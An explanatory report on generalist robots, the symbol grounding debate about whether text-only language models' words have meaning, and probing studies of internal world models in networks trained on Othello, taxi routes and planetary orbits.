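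Gemini Robotics 2 also addresses generalisation to new robot bodies, which Figure's test left out. A smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot's own computer, can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape and sensors are quite different. This isn't zero-shot, but the usual approach has been to start again for each robot.

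Success rates vary widely. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an article by the software vendor eesel AI on Google's own figures, reports that a robot with a two-fingered gripper achieved 89.6% on precise insertion. A robot with a five-fingered hand managed 40% on a ziplock bag and 36% on screwing something in, though it did better at unscrewing. Unscrewing tolerates a loose grip, whereas to screw something in, the hand must keep the object aligned while twisting it. Google states on its chart that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging", and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also reports that dexterity still lags behind the model's other abilities.

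The successor followed on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents it as more dexterous, more reliable and safer, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* says that it can control any type of robot, from tabletop arms to full humanoids. Both descriptions come from the seller and give little indication of how often it would succeed in somebody's kitchen.

Physical Intelligence has done more to find out which data make a robot generalise. It trained several versions of π0.5, a predecessor of its current model π0.7, leaving out a different kind of data each time. It then counted how often the robot followed the instruction in familiar and unfamiliar cases and, for the familiar cases below, how often it completed the task.

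| Training data | Followed instruction, familiar | Succeeded, familiar | Followed instruction, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Without web images and text | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 74% | 67% | 67% |
| Without data from many other environments | 66% | 57% | 33% |

The higher figure for unfamiliar cases in the first row suggests that the two sets differed in difficulty, so comparisons within columns are more reliable than comparisons across them. Web data made no difference to instruction-following in familiar cases but helped with unfamiliar ones, a benefit that a test in the training room would not have shown. Data from many different places mattered most, which fits Figure's experience with Index. In both cases, training on data from a wide variety of places made a robot better at coping with a new home, even though much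 of that data came from different robots or from people.

Robot policies have done worse on tests set by outsiders. In 2025 researchers at Stanford ran the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which competitors' policies attempted 50 long household tasks in a simulator after training on 10,000 recorded demonstrations. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry, which was built from π0.5 and scored 26%. That score included partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it would have been lower under Figure's rules. Newer models would probably do better than this year-old entry, but much of the difference between 26% and Figure's 56% must come from the choice of tasks, because it is far easier to become good at three chores than at fifty. A robot with general physical competence would also do well on tasks that its developers had not chosen.

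### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most widely used generalist robots in public places. A driverless car uses sensor data to choose its movements among strangers who haven't agreed to take part. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

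No household robot is close to this level of reliability. At half a million rides a week, a serious mistake on one ride in 10,000 would mean 50 serious mistakes a week. By comparison, Helix 2.5 failed at four in ten chores.

Driving is easier than housework in that it involves little physical contact, which helps explain the difference. A car only has to control its steering, acceleration and braking, and should touch nothing except the road. Housework consists largely of touching things, and contact makes the physics difficult for both simulators and robots. Waymo's success is therefore strong evidence that machines can perceive a busy street and predict what will happen on it, but weak evidence that they will soon be able to handle the contents of a kitchen cupboard.

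Even in driving, unusual situations cause trouble. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a closed construction area and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, but it stopped driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The car apparently treated the patrol cars as obstacles to pass, where a person would have understood why they were blocking the road, even though Waymo's fleet had driven more miles than anyone could in hundreds of lifetimes.

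### What video leaves out

Figure's bet on Index and Tesla's similar plans depend on robots being able to learn manual skill largely by watching people. Brooks thinks this will fail because cameras do not record touch. He argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all succeeded by learning from large amounts of data, each depended on a good way of capturing the signal. Engineers had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a telephone line must preserve, how to store an image so that neighbouring points stay neighbours, and how to divide writing into useful pieces. There is no such tradition for touch, and nobody can record what a fingertip feels, store it, and play it back to another person.

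Brooks illustrates how much is missing with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed with anaesthetic, and she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles once she has one, and takes about four times as long, although she can see and still feels the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip, while a camera would detect the slip only later, if at all.

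Recordings of people raised Helix 2.5's success rate sixfold a year after Brooks wrote, but this does not refute him, because touch matters little for the chores involved. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, had already pointed out that folding towels needs only simple pinching movements and a precision of one to three centimetres, and that the robot can see whether its grip is right. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that folding is hard for other reasons, since a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to hold it. Figure's earlier success with human video, reported in *Project Go-Big*, was in navigation, which does not depend on fingertip touch either. In that work, a robot learnt to steer through rooms without any training data from robots.

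Google's figures fit Brooks's objection better. People rely on feeling resistance when they seal a bag or screw something in, and the five-fingered hand failed at these tasks more often than not. The figures are not conclusive, because the hand has 22 independent movements to coordinate and might do badly for that reason even with an excellent sense of touch. The gripper's 89.6% on precise insertion also shows that a simple tool can do some exacting work without anything like human fingertips.

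Figure has added some of what Brooks asks for. The fingertips of the Figure 03 can detect a force equal to the weight of three grams, and cameras in its palms show objects that the hand blocks from the head cameras. The Decoder describes how Helix 02 used these sensors to take single pills from a medicine box and push exactly five millilitres from a syringe. These were demonstrations, without published success rates. They also show a limit of learning from video, because recordings of people contain no readings from the robot's fingertips. The robot has to learn what those readings mean from its own experience, which is much scarcer than video.

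Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a device that may make it possible to record touch. It holds a robot hand parallel to a person's hand and about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements, its touch sensors record each contact, and the person feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks considers this a step in the right direction but a long way from human touch, and expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years from profitable use. He has a commercial interest in that forecast because he runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked why it makes them when humanoids are coming. That interest has no bearing on the match experiment.

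The woman with numb fingers eventually lit the match. She was faster and more reliable with normal touch, but vision and her remaining feeling were enough for someone who already knew how matches behave. She had learnt that with working fingertips, so her success doesn't show whether a robot could learn it without touch. Engineers could test this by training the same robot hand on the matchbox twice, once with its touch readings and once without.

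## Can words have meaning for a system that has only read text?

A text-only language model may have learnt from thousands of descriptions of matches without ever encountering one, whereas a robot hand that fumbles with a match is handling a real one. The model can explain how to strike a match safely, but philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the word "match" in its answer refers to anything, or only seems to because the reader knows what matches are.

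### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult who speaks another language would find this very hard but might manage, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. For a learner with neither, every definition would lead from one meaningless shape to several others, and Harnad sees no way for the learner to get off this "merry-go-round".

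Harnad was writing about the AI programs of the time, which applied explicit rules to symbols. Such a program might correctly infer that a mug can leak because it is a container, but "mug" would mean something only to the people reading the output, just as the words in a book mean something only to its readers. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols could mean something without an outside interpreter.

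Harnad's solution was to connect basic words to the senses. One layer of the system would keep a copy of what an object projects onto the senses, which is enough to tell two horses apart. A second layer would pick out the features that horses share and mules lack, which is enough to apply the name "horse". Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features. Language models are neural networks too, but a text-only model receives only tokens, which are as arbitrary as Chinese characters are to someone who can't read them.

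Not every word needs its own link to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after hearing that it is a horse with stripes. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network and examines how many words a person must learn in some other way before the definitions can supply the rest. For example, a dictionary might have three entries: a mug is a cup with a handle, a cup is a mug without a handle, and a handle is the part of a mug that you hold. Someone who understands the other words in these definitions and has seen a mug can work out "handle" and then "cup". Knowing only what a handle is would not be enough, because "mug" and "cup" are defined in terms of each other.

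### The octopus argument

By 2020, language models had become fluent enough for some researchers to credit them with natural language understanding (NLU). *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied the problem to these models through a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself.

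The octopus manages small talk. When the remaining castaway describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get that reply. The castaway accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

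The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to learn how they relate to anything outside language.

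It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data. The first premise is mainly a choice of definition, and the second was a fair description of pretraining in 2020. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which nearly restates the conclusion and so needs its own support. The story supports it mostly by appealing to intuition.

That intuition depends partly on how little the octopus has overheard. Two castaways chatting seldom explain that coconuts are hard or that a bent branch springs back, whereas a language model's training text includes encyclopedias and engineering manuals. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and their replies. But a system that learns general rules does not need to memorise every case, just as a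 pocket calculator does not store the answer to every sum.

Another of their examples reveals a weakness in the argument. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub without seeing one run, and is then asked what a program will output. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests, for example a line stating that the function "double" should return 8 when given 4. Bender and Koller concede that meaning could be learnt from these tests, but only if a human developer had built the learner to recognise and interpret them. Next-token prediction seems to need no such help, because a network will predict the 8 more reliably if it has learnt what the function does. The 8 is only another symbol, but it records what happens when the program runs. Ordinary writing contains many similar records, such as physics problems with solutions and recipes followed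 by comments on how the dish turned out.

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023 this prediction looked wrong. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the octopus. Today's chatbots also learn from human ratings and images, so they are not quite the text-only systems Bender and Koller described, but most of what they can tell you about ropes and levers must come from text. The remaining disagreement is whether a system could give good advice on catapults while its words referred to nothing.

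### From text to social life

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, treat the matter as one of degree. They arrange the experience a language learner could have in five stages, each of which includes the one before. Applied to the warning "careful, that mug is full", the stages might contribute the following:

| Stage | Source of experience | What the learner could pick up |
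|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A limited, selected collection of text | "Full" often describes containers |
| Internet | Text on almost every subject | Full mugs spill, and hot coffee burns |
| Perception | Images, sound and video | What a full mug looks like |
| Embodiment | Acting and sensing the results | How fast one can carry it |
| Social interaction | Dealing with other people | The speaker is worried about the carpet |

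Bender and Koller welcome this idea and cite studies of children that support the top stage. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking families learnt to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart through brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not through Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learnt the name of an object from someone who was looking at it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

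These studies are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, because language models have learnt to write fluent German from text alone, without a partner or television. A machine can evidently make up for the lack of a partner by reading far more words than any child could hear. The higher stages are still useful, though. Text may explain that a full mug should be carried slowly, but the right speed depends on the mug, the floor and the person's hand, and a learner who has carried one knows that speed without reading about it.

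### Meaning as a web of relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, argue that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another, and that it does not always consist of a link to an object. Nobody can point at Tuesday, for example, but a person who knows that it follows Monday, precedes Wednesday and recurs every seven days knows nearly all there is to know about the word. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that determining whether a system has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, not just its training data. If they are right, the octopus argument is inconclusive, because it reasons from the training data alone.

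This works less well for words like "left". A reader without a body could learn that most people write with their right hand, that the heart lies slightly to the left, and that clock hands move right from twelve. These relations would stay consistent if left and right changed places, so the reader would still not know which side was which. A single look at a clock would show them, and they could then apply that to every other sentence about left and right.

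Relations between words therefore supply most of their meaning, but at least some words must be linked to things in the world. In the mug dictionary, one well-chosen link made the other definitions usable. Similarly, after researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes, it could give fairly good codes for other colours.

People born blind provide a natural test of how much can be learned from such relations. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults*, asked blind and sighted people to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour.

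Colour was also the easiest property for sighted people to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learnt about animals mainly by remembering descriptions like "elephants are grey". Their answers suggested that they instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and is shaped somewhat like a bird. Colour is harder to infer this way because closely related animals can differ in colour, as polar bears and black bears do.

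This supports Piantadosi and Hill, because it shows that people can use relations among concepts to infer facts about appearance that nobody told them. It also shows a limit of learning from language, since a blind person may know that elephants are grey and that grey lies between black and white, but cannot pick out the grey object on a table. A language model has the same limitation until it receives images, although it may know more facts about colour because it has read so much about it.

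Unlike text-only models, people born blind can touch, hear and move. They may have stroked a dog, so when they infer that a bat has fur, they know what fur feels like. They are like the person who knows horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. The study shows that language can largely make up for one missing sense, but it cannot show what language would convey to a system with no senses.

### A link to the world and a standard of correctness

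Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Harnad that words must connect to things, but they deny that this requires senses or a body. An internal image of a mug would not solve the problem by itself, because something would still have to connect the image to mugs. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires a system's internal state to carry information about the thing and to have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

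The second condition comes from the philosophy of biology. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Similarly, if an internal state exists because it carried accurate information about mugs, it has a standard of correctness and can be wrong about mugs. A puddle's depth carries information about rainfall, but no process selected the puddle for that purpose, so it can't be wrong about rainfall.

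Text meets the first condition because the people who wrote it had seen, touched and measured things. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because a chain of speakers and writers connects them to people who have handled it. On this view, a language model is one more link in the chain. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, acknowledge that models differ substantially from people in depending entirely on such chains. This matters because someone who has never seen uranium has at least handled other metals and knows what it is for something to be heavy.

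The second condition is harder to meet. Next-token prediction only tests whether the model has predicted the right token, which may belong to a false sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore relies on the later stage of training, in which people rate answers. If a model's answer is that a full mug weighs the same as an empty one, raters will mark it down because it is false. Training then preserves the internal states that help the model produce true statements about mugs. More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone can have this effect in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the next move.

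The philosopher Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training could make the difference between meaning and no meaning, when pretraining provides most of a model's ability. Coelho Mollo and Millière reasonably answer that ability and meaning are separate, since many simple organisms have internal states that represent things. A more serious difficulty is that people reward answers they believe, so training may select for states that track the raters' opinions of the world. This matters little for mugs but could matter a lot for subjects on which raters are often wrong. Rewards from proof checkers and program tests avoid this problem.

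The dispute is still open. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that the kind of grounding that matters is the link between a representation and its object, but considers the problem unsolved. Millière (2026) surveys the wider debate about language models and traces it to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which better models may not resolve.

### When a model also sees and acts

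Most current language models accept images, so the octopus argument's second premise no longer describes them. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs. But the text and photographs have to be connected, because a model that learnt from text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs would have no evidence about which words go with which pictures.

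OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learnt to connect words with images by training on captioned images. It turned each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training made the lists more similar for true pairs and less similar for false ones. Three photographs and their captions, for example, give three true pairs and six false ones. After training on very many pairs, CLIP could choose the best caption for a photograph that was not in its training data.

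In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Searle thought that adding cameras and microphones to the room would not help, because they would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. Images do reach a network as numbers, much as words do, but the numbers in an image are not arbitrary. English speakers could agree to call mugs something else, whereas the numbers in an image of a mug depend on how it reflects light, which people cannot change by agreement.

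Coelho Mollo and Millière have a different reason to doubt that CLIP's representations refer to anything. CLIP was trained only on whether an image and a caption belonged together in the data, never on whether a statement was true. By their standard, a text-only chatbot may refer to mugs while CLIP, which can find a mug in a photograph, does not. This suggests that their kind of grounding is quite different from the ability to recognise things.

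Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to robots. In Google's SayCan (2022), a language model divided a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carried them out. If the robot dropped the apple, nothing changed in the language model, so its words gained no new connection to apples. By contrast, an agent in an experiment by Hill and colleagues (2020) looked at an unfamiliar object in a simulated room and received the text "This is a dax". It was then told to pick up a dax, and earned a reward only if it chose the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's words referred to things, though only to things in the simulation.

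Vision-language-action models resemble the second case more than the first, because their training preserves internal states that help a robot follow instructions. Training with tools can have a similar effect on a model without a body. A model that runs a Java program receives the output that Bender and Koller's imaginary model never received, and if its training rewards correct predictions of that output, what the computer does determines which predictions are correct. A model that uses a tool only after training gets new information from it, but was not trained on whether its predictions matched the tool's output.

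Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, argue that animals first learn how the world responds to their actions, and that human language builds on this knowledge. Many robot models are built in the opposite order, starting from a language model and adding vision and movement later. Pezzulo and colleagues give the example of the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", which requires knowing where the cup is, how to grip it, what would break it and why the speaker cares. They suspect that language alone does not supply enough of this knowledge. Their evidence shows how animals came by it, but not that a machine must acquire it in the same order. Figure's Helix 2.5 also shows that a robot does not have to begin with language.

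### Which arguments bear on which tests

Harnad's argument applies most directly to naming things. A text-only model cannot pick out the mug on the table, for the same reason the octopus could not tell a coconut from a mango. Images remove this obstacle for things that can be seen.

Piantadosi and Hill's argument is the one relevant to prediction. If relations among concepts carry enough information, a model could predict in words that a tipped mug will spill, without having seen one. The blind participants' answers suggest that such predictions would be least reliable for properties that do not follow from anything else the system knows.

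The catapult and bear examples are about intervention, because the castaway needs to know what would happen if she tied or sharpened something. Text can help with this, though Bender and Koller expected it to be useless, because people write a great deal about what they tried and how it turned out. Running programs and moving objects lets a model try things that nobody has written about.

Acting depends on embodiment, one of the stages on Bisk and colleagues' ladder, and on the kind of knowledge that Pezzulo and colleagues describe. A model can plan in words how to carry the mug, but something must still turn those words into motor commands, and the hand must adjust to the weight of the coffee.

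Coelho Mollo and Millière's account does not bear on any of the four tests. They consider a network whose internal numbers were set at random and happened to match those of a trained model exactly. On their view, its words would refer to nothing because it has no history of learning. It would still answer every question about the mug as the trained model does.

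## What do language models know about objects and physics?

Researchers have tested language models on all four abilities in the mug example, and these tests don't depend on whether the models' words refer to anything. Many of the experiments on prediction and intervention used small networks trained on a single kind of data, so their results may not hold for the models people use.

### Naming colours, directions and sensations

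A text-only model cannot see, so a test of whether it can name things must represent them as text. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, represented a direction as a small grid of zeros containing a single 1. In a three-by-three grid, a 1 in the top right corner stood for "northeast". They represented a colour by its red, green and blue intensities, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. They then showed GPT-3 labelled examples from one part of a domain, such as north and east, and asked it to label cases from another part, such as south and west. For colours, the examples were six basic colours and 57 others close to one of them, from a set of 367.

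GPT-3 might have passed by remembering one of the many web pages that list colour codes. To rule this out, the researchers rotated the whole colour space or compass, which changed the answers but kept the relations between them. Someone who is told that east is called "north" can still work out that west must be called "south". In another version they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed the relations too. These are the shares of GPT-3's first answers that were right:

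| Words to be named | True world | Rotated | Shuffled | Guessing within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

Rotation made almost no difference, while shuffling at least halved the scores. GPT-3 was therefore using the relations between the words, as Piantadosi and Hill's account of meaning would predict. The scores were low even with generous marking, which counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", but many of the wrong colours were close to the right ones. GPT-3's answer was on average 96 units from the right colour, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random. The four smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on directions.

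Language models have some of this structure before anyone gives them examples. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared how language models represent colour words with a colour space in which distances reflect how different the colours look to people. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

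Colours and directions are easy to describe with numbers, but the smell of a flower is harder. For *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated on the same 18 scales. Seven scales were for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six were for how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five for how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part. The team then checked whether each model agreed with individual people measurably less than people agreed with one another.

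| Kind of scale | Comparisons in which the model did not fall short |
|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4, which had learnt from images as well as text, had all six successes in the lower two rows. It also improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale relates to vision accounts for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Images probably helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and Gemini, which had also learnt from images, had no successes on the sensory or motor scales. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the link as an association.

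It is also unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from lacking a body. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, later work by Wu and colleagues substantially improved models' ratings by training the models further on some of the human ratings. Training on a few thousand ratings does not give a model a sense of smell, so part of the problem may have been that the models had seldom read how strongly people associate particular words with smell or with their feet. The four models Xu's team tested are also several generations old.

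### How a probe finds a game board

A model can give the right prediction in words because it has read the answer, so some researchers look inside the network for a representation of the situation it is predicting. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so a list of moves does not directly show the colours on the board.

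The team trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each token was the name of a square, and the network was not given the board or the rules. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team left out every training game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

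The team used a probe to test whether the network tracked the state of the board. Each layer of the Othello network produces a list of 512 numbers as it processes a move. The probe is a separate, much smaller network that takes this list and predicts whether a given square is black, white or empty. The team trained it on positions where they knew the answer and tested it on others. If the probe succeeds, the numbers must contain information about the board. But a probe powerful enough to work out the board by itself would also succeed, so the team ran the same test on an Othello network with random settings. The probe was wrong about 26% of the time on that network and 1.7% of the time on the best layer of the trained one.

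Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. The team therefore altered the 512 numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and looked at which moves the network then favoured. Judged against the altered board, its choices contained an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that could never arise in legal play, so the network was evidently using its internal board to choose moves.

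Li's team had needed a fairly complex probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a simple one is enough if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learnt the layout of the board.

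In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. The network's two internal boards looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a rotation the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random patterns given the same treatment. The network had learnt the same structure twice under different names, much as GPT-3 could cope with a rotated compass.

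### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a network can make excellent predictions without a coherent picture of its world. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained three transformers to predict each next turn. One learnt from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varying traffic, and the third from random wandering. The first found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

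Legal turns alone are weak evidence that a network knows the street map, as a variant of Connect Four shows. A player may drop a disc in any column that isn't full. On a grid 1,000 rows high, columns rarely fill up, so a program that picks them at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. A better test takes two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same onward routes after both. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test and the random-walk network scored 0.50. A map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

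They also forced the networks to make detours, by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

| Turns replaced | Shortest-route network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

A forced turn is a small intervention, so the detours are relevant to the third test. Efficient routes give a network no evidence about what follows a wrong turn, but random wandering gives it plenty. Othello gave the same result. A network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, whereas one trained on championship games failed immediately, even though the championship players were far more skilful. Language models learn from text that people wrote for a purpose, which is more like the efficient routes than the random wandering, although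 people do write about their mistakes.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) have since shown that the random-walk network has a much better map than its routes suggest. They could read the taxi's position from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. When they edited those numbers to place the taxi at a different corner, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new corner. They also found that the network encodes the direction of the destination, somewhat like a compass. When they fixed this direction to north, the taxi went north.

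The network's mistakes came mainly from losing track of its position. Its representations of more than 4,500 intersections partly overlap. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, which rarely occurred in training, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then make a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Strengthening the correct signal throughout raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test from 63% to 72%. A faulty map could cause similar failures, but engineers would need to repair it differently.

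This defence does not apply to the two networks trained on shortest routes, which did worst on detours. In these, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. They could track direction but had very little of a map, so Vafa's conclusion still holds for them. Beckmann and colleagues consider the choice of training data the most important influence on whether a map forms.

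### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues moved from streets to physics. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learnt to predict where the planets would go next. The question was whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravitation in doing so:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

The force F depends on the two masses and the distance r between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position, which should have been an easy change if the network had been using Newton's law. The forces it predicted were badly wrong. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted these forces, but the result made no physical sense and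 differed between samples of solar systems.

The network could predict well without the law because orbits are regular. A single planet follows an ellipse, so anyone who identifies the ellipse from part of the path can predict the rest. Kepler did this decades before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical. Knowing the law matters when the situation changes. If the star's mass suddenly doubled, the pull on the planet would double and the old ellipse would be useless, but Newton's law would still give the new path. In terms of the mug example, the orbit network could pass the second test but fail the third.

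### From small networks to frontier models

Next-token prediction can produce an internal model that the network uses, as it did in the small network trained on Othello. But accurate prediction does not guarantee such a model, since the small network in the orbit study predicted accurately without forming one. It is therefore wrong to argue either that prediction must always lead to understanding or that it never can.

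These results are much weaker evidence about what a frontier model has learnt. The orbit network had to discover gravity from coordinates alone. A general language model has been trained on thousands of statements of Newton's law, along with worked examples and explanations of common mistakes, and then trained further on problems with checkable answers. It may still fail to apply the law when nobody has mentioned gravity. The orbit study reported that general language models of 2025 also failed to recover the law when given numbers from an orbit.

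A similar gap appeared in older language models on a simpler task. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models reason at length before they answer, so this result may not apply to them. They could usefully be tested in a similar way, by describing the same table and mug in two ways and comparing the predictions.

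Othello and the Manhattan map are also much simpler than the physical world. They have a limited number of states, and each move leads to exactly one new state, as Beckmann and colleagues point out about their own case. A list of moves contains everything needed to reconstruct an Othello board, but no description of a kitchen is complete enough to reconstruct the kitchen, and even the coffee in a cup can move in more ways than a taxi on a street map. Finding a representation of the board inside a network is therefore good evidence that the network can track a small, exact world from text, but much weaker evidence that it can track the physical world.

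### Textbook physics and actual scenes

Language models now answer written physics questions better than most people who studied physics. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, chosen to be hard to answer with a web search. Experts with doctorates in the relevant subject scored about 70%, while Google reported 91.9% for its Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

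A written physics problem gives the model the facts it needs. For example, "A uniform rod 20 centimetres long projects 12 centimetres over the edge of a table" names the object, gives the lengths and mentions nothing irrelevant. The rod's centre is 10 centimetres from its end, so it lies beyond the edge and the rod falls. To predict whether a mug in a photograph will fall from a cluttered table, the model has to judge how far the base projects over the edge, how full the mug is, and whether the object behind it is holding it in place. The calculation is the same, but the model may get these inputs wrong.

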